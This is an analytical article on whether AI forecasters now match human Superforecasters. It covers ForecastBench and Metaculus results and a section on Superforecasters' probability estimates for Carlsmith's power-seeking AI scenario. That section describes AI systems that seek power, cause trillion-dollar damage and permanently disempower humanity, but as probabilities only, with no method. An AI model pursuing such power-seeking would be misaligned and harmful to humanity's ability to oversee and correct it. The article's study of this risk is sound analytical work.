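By Hatch's own standards, "dark gray swan" isn't a forecast, because it could mean a probability of 0.1% or 10%. He objects to "a distinct possibility" for the same reason. He told Manifold that a forecaster can wait and see when the chance of an outbreak is 2%, but a decision-maker may find that chance too high. A decision-maker worried about AI would need to know the probability. That number would also be hard to check because, as Gardner points out, such events are too rare to show whether even Superforecasters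 can anticipate them.

Hatch gives no dated probability of his own for any AI capability or catastrophe on Manifold or 3 Takeaways, or in his quoted remarks to The Guardian and The New York Times. In a survey published in February 2026, other Superforecasters' median forecast was that AI would beat the Superforecaster baseline on ForecastBench by 2028, according to Good Judgment. The median forecast was 2030 among experts and 2033 among the public. The company stresses that many respondents doubted the milestone would mean much.

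### The panel's forecasts on power-seeking AI

Good Judgment's Superforecasters have also estimated the probability of an AI catastrophe. In 2022 and 2023, the company had them review Joseph Carlsmith's report *Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?*, and Carlsmith described the results in *Superforecasting the premises in "Is power-seeking AI an existential risk?"*. The report considers AI systems that are highly capable, make and carry out plans, and understand the world well enough to see what they would gain from power. It divides the argument for a catastrophe by 2070 into six premises, each conditional on the earlier ones being true.

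The charitable FTX Future Fund started the project, and Open Philanthropy, where Carlsmith worked, took over the funding when FTX collapsed. Twenty-one Superforecasters, ten of them classed as AI experts, answered separately in September 2022. The company then put the questions on a platform where they could challenge one another and revise their answers, and other Superforecasters joined in. After final updates in May 2023, the company took the median of everyone's latest forecast. The public list identifies the reviewers by number, so none of the figures can be attributed to Hatch.

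| Premise | Carlsmith | 21 reviewers, September 2022 (median) | Panel, May 2023 (median) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Such systems are possible and affordable by 2070 | 65% | 67.5% | 80% |
| There are strong incentives to build them | 80% | 85% | 90% |
| Safe ones are much harder to build than unsafe ones that still look attractive | 40% | 50% | 58% |
| Some seek power and do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 30% | 25% |
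| This permanently disempowers nearly all of humanity | 40% | 13.5% | 5% |
| That is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 76.5% | 40% |
| All six | 5% | 0.3% | 1% |

The panel was more pessimistic than Carlsmith about the first three premises, whose probabilities multiply to 42% on the panel's numbers and 21% on his. Their estimates of the chance that AI will do a trillion dollars of damage are fairly close, at about 10% for the panel and 14% for Carlsmith. They disagree more about whether such damage would grow into permanent human disempowerment, which Carlsmith gave a 40% chance and the panel 5%. The sixth premise adds to the gap, but Carlsmith regards it as largely a matter of ethics, on which forecasting skill is less relevant.

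The panel's six medians multiply to about 0.2%, but its overall forecast was 1%. This can happen without anyone making a mistake. Suppose three people judge two premises. The first answers 90% and 20%, the second 20% and 90%, and the third 20% and 20%. The median for each premise is 20%, so the medians multiply to 4%, but the first two people's own answers each multiply to 18%. Some reviewers, however, were inconsistent. One AI expert gave an overall risk of 15%, while their answers to the six premises multiply to about 0.4%.

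The panel also gave artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of mental work, a 12% chance of existing by 2043, 40% by 2070 and 60% by 2100. If AGI did exist by 2070, the panel saw a 6% chance that loss of control would cause human extinction or drastically curtail humanity's future by 2200. Multiplying the 40% by the 6% gives a 2.4% chance of both happening. That is higher than the 1% for Carlsmith's scenario, but the period is 130 years longer and the definitions differ. These opinions date from May 2023. By August 2026, de Neufville was writing that language models could solve important open problems in mathematics.

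Carlsmith lowered his own estimate of the risk only somewhat. The reviewers' written arguments had not moved him much, and he had already taken into account that many thoughtful people worry less than he does. He also doubted how far to trust Superforecasters on long-range questions, where their record is less proven. A separate tournament in 2022 gives little reason to prefer them to specialists. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament* compared Superforecasters with domain experts on 38 questions that resolved by mid-2025, and found them about equally accurate overall. That test covered only three years, and Hatch himself claims good results for no more than one or two, while the panel's final answers were forecasts for 2070, 47 years ahead.

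## Do tests of AI forecasters bear out his claims?

Nobody can score the panel's forecasts for 2070 yet, but researchers have been comparing the accuracy of AI and human forecasts since 2024. Hatch said in 2024 and 2025 that people were ahead, and at the time they clearly were. By the summer of 2026, the best AI systems had roughly caught up on the questions tested, which is evidence against the lasting human advantage he described to The New York Times that February. But none of the tests separates out questions with little data, which his case depends on.

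### How ForecastBench works

ForecastBench is the only leaderboard that compares AI systems with Superforecasters. Every two weeks it issues 500 yes-or-no questions and scores the answers as the questions resolve. Bastani, Kučinskas and Karger explained in *How well can large language models predict the future?* (October 2025) that half are dataset questions, which software generates from public data series. One was whether the Philippines would have more riots over a given 30 days than its recent average. The other half are market questions, which come from four forecasting platforms. One was whether fighting between India and Pakistan would cause at least 100 military casualties by the end of September 2025. Both halves count equally towards the overall score.

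The Superforecasters took part only once. Thirty-nine of them submitted forecasts on 21 July 2024, according to *The Copier Line* (Dominus, 2026), a pseudonymous re-analysis of the benchmark's public data. AI systems have answered new questions since then, so the institute has to correct for differences in difficulty.

For market questions, the correction subtracts the market's squared error from the forecaster's. Suppose an event happens after a forecaster said 70% and the market said 60%. Their squared errors are 0.09 and 0.16, so the forecaster's adjusted score is −0.07. A score below zero means she beat the market. On the 57 market questions from 2024 that had resolved by August 2026, the Superforecasters scored 0.083 and the market 0.100, so their adjusted score was −0.017. The institute then adds a constant, the market's average error over all the questions, so that the result looks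 like an ordinary Brier score.

Dataset questions have no market price, so a statistical model estimates how hard each question was and how good each forecaster is, using everyone's scores at once. This works best when forecasters have answered many of the same questions. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 shared none with the Superforecasters, so Bastani and colleagues had to compare the two through other models that shared some questions with each.

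The correction also assumes that markets were as hard to beat in 2024 as they are now. If prices have become more accurate since then, today's AI systems face a harder test.

### From a 20% gap to parity

Hatch said in December 2024 that AI lagged by 20%. He probably had in mind the original ForecastBench paper, which Tetlock wrote with Ezra Karger and five others. In late 2024, the public's median forecast ranked second on the ForecastBench leaderboard, behind the Superforecasters and ahead of every AI model. A year later, the public's forecast had fallen to 22nd. The best model at that point, GPT-4.5, had a difficulty-adjusted Brier score of 0.101, against 0.081 for the Superforecasters.

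Bastani and colleagues described GPT-4.5's score of 0.101 as 25% worse than the Superforecasters' 0.081, because the gap of 0.020 is 25% of 0.081. The gap is also 20% of 0.101, so one could equally say that the Superforecasters had 20% less error. Hatch didn't say which score he divided by to get his 20%. Anyone who compared his figure with the institute's 25% might wrongly conclude that the gap had grown.

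In February 2026, Good Judgment wrote that Superforecasters were "almost 50% more accurate" than the nearest AI on market questions, with scores of 0.40 and 0.59. On those figures, the AI had 48% more error than the Superforecasters, which means that they had 32% less error than the AI. Good Judgment chose the more flattering comparison. The scores can't be right as printed, since answering 50% every time scores 0.25. The decimal point seems to have been misplaced. Two months later, Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* gave the scores as 0.039 and 0.059.

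The gap in points is safer to quote than any percentage, because even the right percentage depends on the constant that the institute adds. The Superforecasters' market score was about 0.039 in April and 0.060 in August, although their forecasts hadn't changed. Dominus traced the change to the constant, which rose as harder questions entered the pool. An AI that trailed by 0.02 on both dates would have had about 50% more error in April but only a third more in August.

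The Forecasting Research Institute reported that by July several systems were statistically indistinguishable from the Superforecasters, and that the best came from a company called Cassi AI. Cassi's system breaks a question into smaller ones, searches for recent material and discards what is irrelevant or out of date. Several models then make forecasts, and another model reviews their reasoning and produces the final forecast. Cassi also ranked above the Superforecasters on market questions, which no named system had done before.

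In the institute's test, Cassi's p-value was 0.41, meaning that a gap at least as large as the one observed would occur about 41% of the time if the two were equally accurate. The p-value was about 0.15 for the systems from xAI and Google DeepMind. A high p-value doesn't prove equal accuracy, particularly when the human side of the market comparison rests on 57 questions. The institute said the results fit parity better than an AI lead.

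The overall scores were still almost level around September, when Harford (2026), in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?*, reported 68.9 for the Superforecasters and 68.8 for the best AI. Ordinary people averaged 62.8. By then the leaderboard had switched to an index on which perfect foresight earns 100 and always answering 50% earns 50. Harford points out that someone could score 68.9 by giving a 68.9% chance to everything that then happened, so neither side is close to perfect foresight.

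### Did forecasters see it coming?

In October 2025, Bastani and colleagues extended the trend and expected parity in November 2026, with a range from December 2025 to January 2028. Respondents to the institute's February 2026 expert survey expected a longer wait. The Superforecasters gave the earliest median date, but even they didn't expect AI to beat their baseline until 2028. AI had come within a tenth of a point by September 2026, so 2028 looks late.

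Good Judgment objected at the time to the institute's summary, which called Superforecasters the "most bullish" group. It pointed to their written reasons, which showed that many who gave an early date thought a win would mean little, because the human baseline was frozen and so many questions were rich in data. This is a useful correction to the headline, but "most bullish" accurately described the group with the earliest date, and the summary, as Good Judgment quotes it, did say that people disputed the milestone's significance.

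One respondent warned that if enough systems enter, one will eventually pass the mark by luck. This is a serious problem, since Dominus counted 527 entries with enough resolved market questions to test. But luck is a weaker explanation for several companies reaching about the same level at once. Another Superforecaster expected the last bit of improvement to be "brutally hard for AI", but it took about five months.

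Skilled forecasters seem to make this mistake often. Alexander writes that top human and AI forecasters have underestimated AI progress every year. He cites the summer of 2026, when they gave AI a 5% chance of solving a Millennium Problem that year. These problems are a short list of famous open questions in mathematics.

### Hatch's answer to Scott Alexander

Hatch's summer 2026 essay replied to Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, in which Alexander judged the best people and the best bots too close to tell apart. Hatch called claims that AI surpasses Superforecasters "interesting hypotheses, not established facts". Alexander hadn't claimed that AI was better, but Hatch's objections also apply to claims of parity.

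He objected that the human baseline was two years old and that newer AI systems had answered none of the same questions. Both points are true, and the institute confirmed the second. It responds that its correction for question difficulty works. In simulations, the corrected scores correlated at 0.91 with forecasters' true ability, compared with 0.64 for plain Brier scores. Dominus also checked whether the 2024 questions had happened to suit people, and found almost no effect. So question difficulty probably didn't produce the parity. But the correction doesn't show how well Superforecasters would do today, now that they could use AI themselves.

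Hatch also complained that the benchmark leaves out the teamwork that makes his panel good. His company says the 2024 participants worked alone, under time pressure, with about eight people on each question. A basic job for a client has 16 or more, who can discuss the question and update their forecasts. Given the tournament's evidence that teams forecast better, the Superforecaster baseline probably understates what the panel can do. But the benchmark uses the median of the Superforecasters' forecasts, so it captures some of the benefit of a crowd. A reader who commented on a forum copy of the Forecasting Research Institute's *How well can large language models predict the future?* thought the comparison was unfair to AI because it set one model against a whole crowd. Nobody has measured how much the missing discussion would have added.

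His point about question writing is harder to test because no leaderboard scores it. Good Judgment says that in its own trials, AI wrote questions with ambiguous terms and wrongly assumed that some data existed. This supports a human role in choosing what to ask, but it doesn't show whether humans or AI give better answers. Hatch also writes in his essay that the company is building AI tools to generate questions, so he evidently expects AI to do some of this work.

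### Tests on the same questions

The forecasting platform Metaculus avoids the problem of the old baseline by giving people and bots the same questions. For its *FutureEval Spring Results*, ten Metaculus Pros and the ten best bots forecast 99 questions in early 2026. Metaculus had picked the bots by their results on other questions, so luck on these 99 couldn't get a bot onto the team. The Pros had three days for each question, saw one another's forecasts and could discuss them in comments. The bots answered in the last hour and a half and couldn't see what the Pros had said.

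For a question with set answers, the bots' score is 100 × ln(b/p), where b and p are the probabilities that the bot team and the Pros, respectively, gave to what happened. A negative score means the Pros did better. The third column of the table illustrates each average with an example.

| Season | Pros' average lead, points per question | Bots' probability if the Pros gave the outcome 60% | Statistically significant? |
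|---|---|---|---|
| Third quarter 2024 | 11.3 | 53.6% | Yes |
| Fourth quarter 2024 | 8.9 | 54.9% | No |
| First quarter 2025 | 17.7 | 50.3% | Yes |
| Second quarter 2025 | 20.03 | 49.1% | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | 1.25 | 59.3% | No |
| Summer 2026 | 0.26 | 59.8% | No |

The Pros' lead over the bots was largest in the second quarter of 2025, so Hatch had good grounds for telling The Guardian that September that people still had an advantage. By the summer of 2026 the lead had almost disappeared. Wilson gives a p-value of 0.935 for that summer, which means that luck alone would nearly always produce a gap at least that big. Individual Pros did better than the team comparison suggests. Four of the ten beat every bot, though nine had done so in the spring.

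Hatch correctly writes in his essay that Metaculus Pros are not Good Judgment Superforecasters. His company requires people to forecast on at least 100 questions on its public platform before it considers certifying them, and it has its forecasters work in teams. But he offers no evidence that his panel would beat the Pros, who could also discuss their forecasts. In July, Good Judgment noted that the Pros had led AI in every quarterly contest "by a large margin". The 2026 results no longer fit that description. If the Pros' earlier wins are evidence for human forecasters, their ties must also count as evidence.

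Metaculus also runs a seasonal Cup that is open to people and bots. People took the top two places in spring 2026, and a bot from the company Preseen came third. In July, Metaculus forecasters gave a bot a 15% chance of winning the summer Cup. AI systems then took first and second place, according to AFP (*Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future*, October 2026) and the Hindustan Times (*Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, September 2026). No AI had won before. The 15% forecast earns a Brier score of 0.72, though one surprise is little evidence of how good the forecasters are.

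The Cup is weaker evidence than the team comparison because it has only about fifty questions and much of the ranking depends on luck. Only two people from the spring top ten were in the top ten again in July, according to Astral Codex Ten, and one of Preseen's bots was in 40th place.

### What do the tests show about sparse data?

ForecastBench's market questions are the closest to what Hatch has in mind, but many don't involve sparse data. Good Judgment points to one about whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, which anyone can approach with climate data. Dominus found that half the market questions had a price within five points of 0% or 100%, so they were nearly settled before anyone made a forecast.

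AI systems also receive a recent market price with each question, and some copy it. When the institute withheld the price from its own test models, which had no access to news either, they scored 51.5 on market questions, barely above the 50 for always answering 50%. With the price they scored 68.1, and they would have scored 70.9 by copying it exactly. That fits Hatch's suspicion that machines lack judgment of their own. But the Superforecasters saw the prices too. In August 2026 they were 4.7 points above the score for copying the price exactly, and Cassi was 5.7 above it, so the best AI seems to improve on the price about as much as they do. Neither lead is statistically significant after Dominus's correction for testing 527 entries.

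Hatch's division of labour wouldn't predict the results on interest rates. The Financial Times tested an AI system on Fed decisions from November 2024 onwards and found it no better than the market, which Superforecasters have beaten. Good Judgment says the system relied heavily on market prices, and that its forecast of a September 2025 cut dipped below 90% while the panel stayed at 100%. The test used past events, and *AI forecasting in 2026*, a review of Metaculus's analyses, warns that such tests can leak the answers to the AI. But a leak would have helped the AI, so it can't explain why the system failed to beat the market. People therefore stayed ahead on a subject with decades of data, while Cassi caught up with them on market questions. There have been few Fed meetings, though, so this contrast may not last.

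Metaculus's questions cover geopolitics, elections, economics and sport, but its headline averages combine all these topics, and the questions resolve within months. The averages therefore can't show whether people keep an advantage in forecasting wars or coups a year ahead. Good Judgment says language models haven't equalled its panel in client work, where such questions are common, but it admits that the sample is small and gives no scores.

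The evidence on conditional questions supports Hatch better. When the Forecasting Research Institute tested them around late 2025, AI did significantly worse on them than on ordinary questions. In November 2026, the experts Alexander consulted had the impression that AI was still behind top Superforecasters on conditional questions, and they expected to have a proper measurement in a few months.

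De Neufville's change of mind in August 2026 poses a more basic challenge to Hatch. He used to think that AI lacked the feel people get from experience for how things tend to go. He now thinks this matters less, because people often use judgment as a shortcut when a full analysis would take too long, and an AI system can do the analysis. For one Cup question, Preseen's system read election results in Amharic in PDFs from Ethiopia's electoral board. A forecaster who couldn't read them would have had sparse data on that question. Some of the advantage people had when data seemed sparse may therefore have come from questions where the data were only tedious to collect. De Neufville concedes that AI systems are sometimes overconfident and miss connections that other forecasters would make, and he compares their tournament successes to exhibition results.

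### Who has a stake, and has anyone accepted his challenge?

De Neufville works with Preseen, so he has a commercial interest too. So do the founders who told Alexander about their profits. One said his AI had turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, and another claimed to be beating the stock market by 25%. Alexander believes them but gives no trading records, and we should expect a few spectacular winners when many people bet. The firms clearly have an advantage on price. FutureSearch's system took five minutes and $8 to give Alexander an estimate of 7% for the chance of halving the rate of colds by 2040. A human superforecaster he asked said 5–10%. Hatch, for his part, ends his essay by reminding readers that his company owns the trademarks on "Superforecaster" and "Superforecasting" and is happy to discuss their commercial use.

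Tetlock co-founded Good Judgment and is president of the Forecasting Research Institute, whose finding Hatch disputes. The institute announced parity in its own name, not as Tetlock's personal view. In their 2015 book, Tetlock and Gardner expected people to keep an advantage where judgment matters. Harford also cites research in which Tetlock, Mellers and Hal Arkes found that taking part in forecasting tournaments tends to reduce political polarisation. That would be a reason for people to keep forecasting even if machines were more accurate.

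Hatch proposes a contest in which Superforecasters and AI get the same questions, start time, information and scoring rules. He invited Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, xAI, Meta and Microsoft, among others, and said the response so far had been "crickets". The labs may see little to gain from beating a small company's panel, so their silence isn't evidence that they expect to lose. As of early December 2026, there appears to be no public announcement that any lab has accepted, or that Good Judgment has released the AI forecasting and question-writing tools Hatch said it was building.

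The Forecasting Research Institute planned a new round with Superforecasters for autumn 2026, which would at least replace the old baseline. Good Judgment said in July that repeating the 2024 design would only "reset the clock". It wants forecasters to update their answers over time, on questions that decision-makers have chosen.
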